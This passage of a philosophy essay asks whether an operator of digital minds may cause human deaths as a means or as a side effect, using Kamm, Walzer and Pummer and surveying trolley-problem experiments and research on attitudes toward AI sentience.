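McMahan describes a rival doctrine, the "priority of combatants", which puts soldiers' safety first. Whichever view is right about war, the operator has a weaker case than a soldier for putting itself first, because it usually risks only money.

### Safer ways to run the minds

The rules of war suggest that an operator should start by warning people and helping them move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites rules of customary humanitarian law that require armies to take all feasible precautions, to warn civilians of attacks where circumstances permit, and to move civilians under their control away from military targets where feasible. It notes that philosophers' examples of permissible bombing never mention a duty to warn or remove anyone. The operator in Heat could likewise warn the ten residents months in advance and pay for new homes. A resident who refused to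 leave would not thereby have agreed to die, and the operator would have to consider moving the computers instead.

The minds lose nothing if the computers are moved, because they can have the same lives somewhere else. The only reason not to move the computers is the expense to the operator, and saving money does not justify ten deaths.

The minds may lose very little if the operator slows the computation. Suppose the heat would kill people at full speed but be harmless at half speed. Eighty years of experience would then take a mind 160 calendar years instead of eighty, but the experiences would be the same. The mind could still lose something if the hardware wore out first, or if it wanted to keep up with friends who ran faster. Walzer's demand might require the operator to accept losses like these on the minds' behalf.

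Running fewer minds is a harder choice. Suppose 900,000 would be safe and only the last 100,000 make the heat deadly. Necessity does not rule out running the full million, because a smaller population is not the same good. Proportionality may not rule it out either, since under the invented figures used earlier, benefits worth 100 lives are enough to justify ten side-effect deaths. Walzer's demand is more likely to rule it out. If the last 100,000 minds have not been created, leaving them uncreated makes none of them worse off, so it is a modest thing to ask to save ten lives. If all the minds already exist, the operator would have to shut down 100,000 of them, and the burden would fall on beings who did not choose to endanger anyone. The operator should move or slow them instead, if it can.

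What an operator must do also depends on its equipment. Kamm notes that an army with primitive weapons may be permitted to cause civilian deaths that would be forbidden to an army with precise weapons. This could give an operator a reason not to buy good cooling. Walzer's demand reduces that incentive, because it implies that the operator should be willing to pay for the cooling.

### How cheaply could humanity be spared?

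Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources between humans and super-beneficiaries. Humans could receive everything, nothing, or 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider the 0.01% option about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think that, from an ordinary human perspective, it might be more than 90% as desirable as giving humans everything.

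The second figure depends on their assumption that digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. If the economy grew to 10,000 times its present size, a 0.01% share would equal everything the world produces today, and if it grew a millionfold, the share would be a hundred times as much. Most people would find it hard to use the rest.

In a world that rich, an agent who would not give up 0.01% of the benefit to keep humanity alive could hardly claim to be trying to spare humans. Letting them starve or freeze so that digital minds could have that last 0.01% would therefore be unjustified by Walzer's standard, even if nobody intended the deaths.

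A strict total utilitarian could reject this division because even a small human share could support many digital lives instead. If the world's resources could support a quadrillion digital lives, 0.01% of them could support 100 billion, far more than the number of humans alive today. Shulman and Bostrom offer the division as a compromise, partly to hedge against moral error and partly to avoid conflict, so it does not depend on persuading total utilitarians that it is best.

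Even people who accept the compromise might not keep to it. Shulman and Bostrom think it is harder to stop one side from later trampling the other than to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do well. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. Without something like this, an operator could not excuse a plan that endangered humans by promising them a share they were unlikely to keep.

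### When sparing humans is expensive

The argument is much weaker before the world becomes rich. In an economy ten times the size of today's, 0.01% of output would be a thousandth of what the world produces now, too little to keep eight billion people alive. The economy would take about 35 years to become 10,000 times larger at 30% growth a year, and more than 300 years at 3%. During that time humans would need a much larger share, which would take much more from digital minds.

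Shulman and Bostrom describe how such a period could become deadly. If companies keep producing digital minds for as long as their work covers the cost of running them, wages could fall to that cost, which might be too little for a human to live on. More support for the minds would allow more copies of them, so their claims could never be fully met.

But part of that shortage would result from choosing to make copies so quickly. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. They expect societies would then limit reproduction, perhaps with quotas or by making parents post a bond large enough to support their children. Similar limits on copying would harm no existing human and could last until there was enough for everyone. A company that made copies as fast as it could would have trouble claiming that the resulting human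 deaths were unavoidable.

Local conflicts can also occur in a rich world. The ten residents gain nothing from humanity's overall share if none of it reaches them. But wealth makes it easier to rehouse them, so local deaths would usually be avoidable too. The exceptions are emergencies, such as the flood that leaves an operator no other safe place for existing minds.

Some losses are also hard to make up for with money. A community that has lived in one valley for centuries may not regard a larger house elsewhere as a replacement, and a fortune might not keep humans alive if computing made the Earth too hot to live on. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so minds that could collect their energy in space could leave the planet alone and give up very little energy, but this option would not be open to minds that depended on power stations on the ground.

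### Using people to spare them something worse

Using people as a means is sometimes the safest option for them. In Kamm's example, we may not paralyse a man's legs as a means to some greater good, but we may achieve that good in a way that kills him as a side effect. She thinks we may then paralyse him instead, partly because this is much better for him. She calls this the principle of secondary permissibility, because paralysing him is permissible only as a substitute for something else we were permitted to do.

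Her principle requires an agent to choose, from the options it could reasonably take, the one that harms the person least. It does not imply that we may kill someone whenever we may let him die.

Suppose the operator has moved a million existing minds out of the flood, and their lives are important enough to justify the deaths of ten residents from the heat they produce. The operator then discovers that pumps could carry the heat away, but running them would take half the power those ten people have stored for winter. The residents would survive, though some would lose fingers to frostbite. If taking people's power is a way of using them, taking it might be impermissible if it were the only way to save the minds. Under Kamm's principle, the operator may take it when the alternative is killing the same ten people. If a third of the power would run the pumps, the operator may not take half.

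The principle gives much less help to an operator that wants to create new minds. If creating them could not justify ten deaths, the operator can't justify causing frostbite as a substitute for those deaths. It also can't take the residents' power merely because the heat would harm them more, if using another site would spare them both the heat and the loss of power.

The people who lose the power must usually be the ones who would otherwise have died. Draining batteries in another village would harm people whom the heat did not threaten. Kamm thinks a large enough difference in harm might justify even this. She supposes, for the sake of argument, that an army may kill hundreds of civilians as a means instead of causing a million others to die as a side effect.

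### Would the residents otherwise have been harmed?

In *Against substitutive harm*, Schwartz (2016) rejects Kamm's principle. He argues that the people harmed under it may be worse off than they would otherwise permissibly have been, and that harming them is morally no different from the ordinary cases of harming people as a means that nonconsequentialists condemn.

One version of this objection starts from the duty to minimise harm. Once the operator can protect the residents with pumps, it may no longer let the heat kill them, because it has a less harmful alternative. Death is then no longer a permissible outcome to compare with taking their power. If the only remaining comparison is with leaving the residents alone, taking their power makes them worse off.

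Pummer describes a reply based on the philosopher Peter Graham's interpretation of Kamm. We ask whether the deaths from the heat would be proportionate to the good, rather than whether letting the heat kill the residents would be permissible overall. The deaths would still be proportionate, even though the pumps make them unnecessary. On this interpretation, taking the power is permissible because it achieves the same good as a proportionate act that would harm the residents more.

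This avoids the circle but leaves open what the operator would actually have done. Perhaps it would have given up on the minds if it could not take the power, in which case the residents would have kept both their lives and their fingers. Kamm extends her principle to such cases, arguing that the victims are worse off only because the agent has declined to do something it was able and permitted to do. The extension does not apply if soldiers could not have carried out the deadlier attack, or if only somebody else could have.

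Pummer is inclined to reject the extension, and cites work by Kerah Gordon-Solmon that also makes secondary permissibility depend on what people would actually do. Without such a limit, a company could acquire permission to take people's power by building a machine that might permissibly kill them, even if it would never switch the machine on. But with the limit, a ruthless operator that would let the heat kill the residents is permitted to take their power, while a kinder one that would not may have to let the minds die. This result seems easier to accept than the first, because the residents do better under the kinder operator. It is still a serious loss if a million existing minds die when causing frostbite would have saved them.

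### Does the victim have to agree?

Pummer thinks that whether people may be used in this way also depends on what they consent to. Someone might tell an agent not to harm her, but to paralyse her rather than kill her if it is going to harm her anyway. Pummer calls this contrastive consent. She has given up her complaint against being paralysed rather than killed, without agreeing to either harm. The residents would probably say something similar about their power, even if they thought the operator should leave them alone.

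If a victim refuses this consent, Pummer thinks the agent may not use her but may still kill her as a side effect. A resident near the data centre could therefore protect her battery by insisting that she would rather die of heat. In *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, Graham (2023) finds the requirement implausible and notes that people do not say such things. He thinks it is clearly permissible to choose the option that harms a victim less if she is indifferent. At most, she must not actively prefer the deadlier option, and even that preference might not matter if the lesser harm is only a broken arm.

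Pummer has a better answer for when other people are at risk. He imagines a trolley about to kill ten people. We can turn it, killing two others, or throw one of those two in front of it, paralysing him but saving everyone else. Pummer thinks we may throw this person even if he refuses contrastive consent, because he would have a duty to choose this himself. Being paralysed is no worse for him than being killed, and it saves the life of the other of the two.

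The same reasoning applies to one resident whose battery could run the pumps for the whole settlement. If she and her nine neighbours would otherwise die, taking some of her power would save them and leave her better off. She could not reasonably insist that all ten die so that nobody used her property. Since heat usually threatens everyone nearby, this argument from duty may justify more at a data centre than any argument from consent.

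Graham also denies that harming someone as a means is, in itself, more seriously wrong than harming someone as a side effect. He imagines two buttons, each certain to save five people from a trolley. The first has a tiny chance of doing so by turning the trolley onto someone and killing him. The second has the same chance of doing so by throwing someone else at the trolley and paralysing him. It seems obvious that we should press the second. But if paralysing someone as a means were more seriously wrong than killing someone as a side effect, pressing the second button would have the greater expected wrongness. Graham concludes that some ways of harming people to save others are permissible and some are not, even though the impermissible ones are not more seriously wrong.

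If he is right, it is a mistake to represent the difference between Heat and Scan by requiring the operator to produce a larger benefit in Scan. His example is persuasive about tiny risks of using someone, but it applies less clearly to an operator who knows that it will use a particular person.

The principle of secondary permissibility also creates a problem for the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine may permit an agent to kill several people as a side effect while forbidding it to kill fewer of the same people intentionally. Kamm's principle would remove this oddity. She accepts that we may kill one man as a means if we could otherwise permissibly kill both him and another man as a side effect. Øverland (2016), in *Why Kamm's Principle of Secondary Permissibility Cannot Save the Doctrine*, replies that the principle permits killings that conflict with double effect. Suppose the heat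 will kill all ten residents unless the operator deliberately kills one of them to free enough common power for the pumps. Nine would live, and the tenth would be no worse off than if the heat had killed him. But this is Clearance with a single victim, so a traditional defender of double effect must forbid the killing, even if the doctrine would allow the operator to let all ten die.

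## Do people's judgements support the distinction?

The dispute over secondary permissibility, like most of the earlier disputes, depends on what seems right in invented cases. Norcross's classroom polls suggested that such judgements can be unstable. Psychologists have since put similar cases to much larger groups, and have usually found that people disapprove more of killing someone as a means than as a side effect. But the difference is small unless the killer also uses physical force on the victim, which an operator working through machines doesn't need to do.

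### A man or a weight on the loop

In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) put trolley cases to about 5,000 people on a public website, mostly from English-speaking countries. They compared only each person's first judgement, so that one case could not influence the answer to another. They found that 89% thought it was permissible for a passenger to turn a runaway train away from five people and towards one, but only 11% thought it was permissible for a bystander to shove a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the train.

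Shoving a man differs from turning a train in several ways, so Hauser and colleagues also used two versions of the Loop Case that were meant to differ only in the victim's role. In one, hitting a heavy man stops the train. In the other, hitting a heavy object stops it, and a man standing in front of the object dies. In the first version, 56% of people said turning the train was permissible, compared with 72% in the second.

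The gap is in the direction the doctrine of double effect predicts, but most people still approved when the man's body stopped the train. If these answers are evidence of what is right, they suggest that harming someone as a means can be permissible but needs a stronger justification than harming someone as a side effect. Kamm would not expect a ban in this case, since she denies that someone who turns the trolley in Loop intends to hit the man.

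A difference between groups also doesn't show that most individuals accept the principle. When people saw both loop cases in one session, only 5.8% judged them differently. The researchers thought the similar wording might have prompted identical answers, so they sent the other case to people who had seen only one and whose answer fitted the principle, on average about 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 33% judged the two cases differently. Catholics, whose tradition produced the doctrine, were no more likely than people with no religion to judge the cases differently within a session.

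Few people could explain the difference they saw. Hauser and colleagues set aside answers that added new assumptions to the story and accepted any factual difference between the cases as an adequate explanation, but only 30% of those who approved of turning the train but not of shoving the man gave one. For the loop cases, only three of 23 did. *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) found that people generally mentioned physical contact, or the difference between acting and failing to act, when these affected their judgements, but did not generally mention the difference between means and side effects.

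Hauser and colleagues compare moral judgement to grammar, because speakers follow rules that they can't state. The comparison could explain how a principle guides people without their noticing, but it doesn't show that the principle is correct. English speakers' judgements largely settle what is grammatical in English, whereas most people could be wrong about when killing is permissible.

### Intention and muscle power

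In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) used four versions of the footbridge case to try to separate intention from personal force, their term for force on the victim that comes from the agent's own muscles. People thought it less acceptable to push the man with a pole than to drop him through a trapdoor by pressing a switch. It made no significant difference whether the agent stood nearby or touched the man with his hands. The agent uses the man's body to stop the trolley in all four versions, so a principle about means can't explain why people objected more to the pole.

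In a second experiment, 366 people each rated one of four cases on a nine-point scale. Two were loop cases, in which either a man or a weight stops the trolley. In the other two, the agent has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will save the five, and a man is in his way. In one, the agent runs into the man and knocks him off as a side effect, and in the other he deliberately pushes him aside. Only the deliberate push received significantly lower ratings. This case is closer to Clearance than to Scan because the agent is removing an obstacle.

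The two loop cases received similar ratings, which contradicts the finding of Hauser and colleagues. Greene and colleagues attribute the earlier result to its wording, which called the man a "heavy object" when his body stopped the train. Some people may have been reacting to that description rather than to the man's role. But the new comparison was fairly small, with 152 people judging one loop case and 74 the other, so it could have missed a modest difference.

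Greene and colleagues also reanalysed 19 cases from the 2006 study by Cushman and colleagues. Participants in that study used a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), with 4 meaning permissible.

| | Average rating for harm as a means | Average rating for harm as a side effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 | 1.61 |
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 | 0.67 |

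People therefore distinguished means from side effects even when nobody pushed anyone, but much less sharply. The lower row is the better guide to a data centre, where scanners, vents and switches cause the deaths.

### Larger samples

*The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) combines 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. It reports differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. When separate groups rated harm as a means and harm as a side effect, their ratings differed by 0.99 standard deviations if harming someone as a means involved personal contact and by 0.41 if it did not. When the same people rated both, the differences were 0.71 and 0.24. The estimates without contact are uncertain, and the margin of error on the 0.41 runs from almost zero to 0.8.

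Results for the loop cases vary even more. Feltz and May report that John Mikhail found a gap similar to Hauser and colleagues', with 48% approving when the man stops the trolley and 62% when an object does. But in a study by Zimmerman, 89% approved in both cases, and in one of May's own, 77% did. Feltz and May think that studies without a gap probably had too few participants to detect one. They also point out that a modest average gap could result from about half of people drawing a strong distinction and the other half drawing none. This would fit the finding that only a third of the people Hauser and colleagues wrote to treated the loop cases differently.

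People also seem to draw the distinction when nobody dies. In an example from Feltz and May, spilled bleach is about to ruin five rare books. It seems worse to block the bleach with someone else's book than to divert it towards that book. Experiments on property damage and pollution have found a similar difference even when the harm involved no personal contact. Feltz and May suggest the distinction might matter least when lives are at stake, because people may think nobody is entitled to risk killing others either way. If so, the public might care whether an operator damaged people's property as a means or as a side effect, but care much less about the difference between Scan and Heat. Too few studies have used non-lethal cases to test this.

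In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website to judge three trolley cases. Averaged across countries, 81% would turn the trolley onto an ordinary side track, 72% would turn it onto a loop where a man's body stops it, and 51% would push a man off a footbridge. The order was the same in every country. The nine-point drop from the side track to the loop fits a small objection to harming someone as a means, and the further 21-point drop fits a larger objection when the agent also pushes the victim. But the first two cases differ in track layout as well as in the victim's role, and the study did not include a loop on which an object stops the trolley.

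The strength of the objection varies much more between studies than the order does. Only 11% of the people in the earlier study by Hauser and colleagues approved of the footbridge killing. Some of the difference may come from the question, since Hauser and colleagues asked what was permissible and Awad and colleagues asked what the bystander should do. The samples also differed. About 20,000 of the Moral Machine visitors gave personal details, and of these, three-quarters were men and three-quarters were under 32. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that younger generations accept such killings more readily. Nor do website visitors represent all of humanity. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that people in a horticultural population in Nicaragua showed high acceptance of sacrificing one person. These surveys therefore can't be used to determine how much more good is needed to justify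 Scan than Heat.

### Does disapproval come first?

The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a side effect intentionally if the effect is bad. In his best-known example, a company chairman approves a new programme only because it will make money, knowing it will also harm the environment. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme will instead help the environment, and he again approves it only because it will make money, most people say he did not help the environment intentionally.

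This could make the doctrine of double effect circular. If people call a harm intentional because they already disapprove of it, they can't give the intention as their reason for disapproving. For example, someone who thinks digital minds could never be worth ten human lives might say that the operator in Heat killed the residents intentionally, while someone who cares a great deal about the minds might call the same deaths a side effect. Their disagreement would be about whether the deaths were justified, even though it seemed to be about the operator's state of mind.

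The threat to the trolley experiments is smaller. Hauser and colleagues changed what stopped the train and asked people whether turning it was permissible, not what the agent intended. People's disapproval could not have affected what stopped the train. Feltz and May consider whether Knobe's effect might instead hide the distinction, by making a bad side effect seem as intentional as a harm used as a means. They doubt it, because people would then condemn both acts, whereas most people approved of both in the loop studies that found no gap. Other experiments have also found that people call a side-effect death in trolley cases less intentional than a death used as a means.

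A defender of the doctrine can add that harming the environment intentionally is not the same as aiming to harm it. We can blame the chairman for knowingly doing damage and still accept that the damage was not part of his plan. This reply is fair, but it is harder to apply when we have no independent way to tell what the plan included. A jury asked whether the operator in Vacancy intended the residents' deaths might instead judge whether the operator was callous. Quong's test is less vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't depend on what the operator intended.

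### When the beneficiaries are digital

No experiment seems to have tested whether people distinguish means from side effects when humans die for the benefit of digital minds. The closest research concerns whether people care about artificial minds at all.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, asked people to imagine robots indistinguishable from humans. In one of their six studies, people felt less comfortable about interacting with someone in a photograph if the researchers said the person was really an advanced robot. In another, people who read about such robots working in hazardous conditions were less willing to believe that the robots could comprehend harm, and showed less moral concern for them. De Freitas and colleagues compare this to the way people who eat meat play down what animals can feel. They also cite Caviola and colleagues (2019), who found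 that people showed more moral concern for humans with severe mental disabilities than for more intelligent monkeys.

These findings suggest that many people would not accept that digital minds have welfare that counts, even if an experimenter told them to assume it. They would then see both Scan and Heat as killing ten people for nothing, and might condemn the two acts equally even if they normally distinguish means from side effects. Finding no difference between the two judgements would therefore be weak evidence that people reject the distinction, unless the researchers also checked whether participants believed the minds' welfare counted.

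Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, notes that the public is currently sceptical about AI sentience, but that people might come to see some AI systems as sentient beings with limited rights, as many now see animals. When Caviola and Saad asked experts what share of citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds, the median answer was 50%. However, people who want to protect digital minds from cruelty need not think that any human should die for them. Some of the experts also thought that people would be more generous when resources were abundant, whereas resources are scarce in Seizure and Clearance.

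Experiments that describe an AI on its own can't measure that trade-off. In one experiment from *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), people read about an AI's sentience and its workday, then answered questions about moral treatment, perceived harm and caution towards AI. A more direct test would describe Scan to some people and Heat to others, with humans benefiting in half the versions and digital minds in the rest. It would also need to vary whether the minds already exist, since people who seem to object to killing for the sake of digital lives might really be objecting to killing for the sake of new ones.

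### Do the judgements track moral reasons?

Few philosophers think a killing is harder to justify just because the killer uses personal force, meaning the force of their own muscles, so Greene and colleagues see their results as a challenge to anyone who defends double effect on the grounds that it is intuitive. According to Feltz and May, Joshua Greene later argued that harming someone as a means, doing so actively and using personal force together trigger a mental alarm that responds to typical violence. If he is right, people object to shoving a man off a footbridge mainly because it resembles an assault, and we can infer little from that judgement about a machine that scans brains.

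People may also be responding to risks they know from real life. Shoving a man in front of a trolley would probably fail to stop it, and then six people would die. Greene and colleagues asked participants what they thought would really happen, and those who expected a worse result than the story described gave the act lower ratings. The researchers acknowledge that people may have invented these expectations afterwards to justify their ratings. Personal force still affected ratings after the researchers controlled for these expectations, so doubts about whether the plan would work are at most part of the explanation.

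Defenders of the distinction can reply that the psychological origin of a judgement doesn't settle whether it is true. Feltz and May compare this to sight: we need open eyes to see that an object is red, but they don't make it red. Personal force might likewise help us notice that someone is being used, and being used could be a good reason to object even when nobody pushes anyone. But the agent in the trapdoor case uses the man just as obviously as the agent with the pole does, and people still objected less to the trapdoor. As Feltz and May point out, defenders of double effect don't usually think the distinction is hard to notice.

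The reply is right that an unreliable judgement can still be true. Someone who fears a snake only because it is ugly may be right that it is dangerous, though its ugliness is no evidence of that. If our reactions to footbridge cases are similarly poor evidence, the case for the distinction has to depend more on arguments that experiments on violence do not refute, such as Walen's about dividing up the world's resources.

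Explaining away the difference between two judgements also doesn't tell us which one to correct. Perhaps the alarm makes Scan seem worse than it is, and we should judge it as leniently as Heat. Or Heat may seem better than it is, because a death from a distant computer's waste heat sets off no alarm. Nye's doubts about side-effect killing also support judging Heat more harshly. Someone who gives up the distinction could therefore just as reasonably become stricter about Heat as more lenient about Scan.
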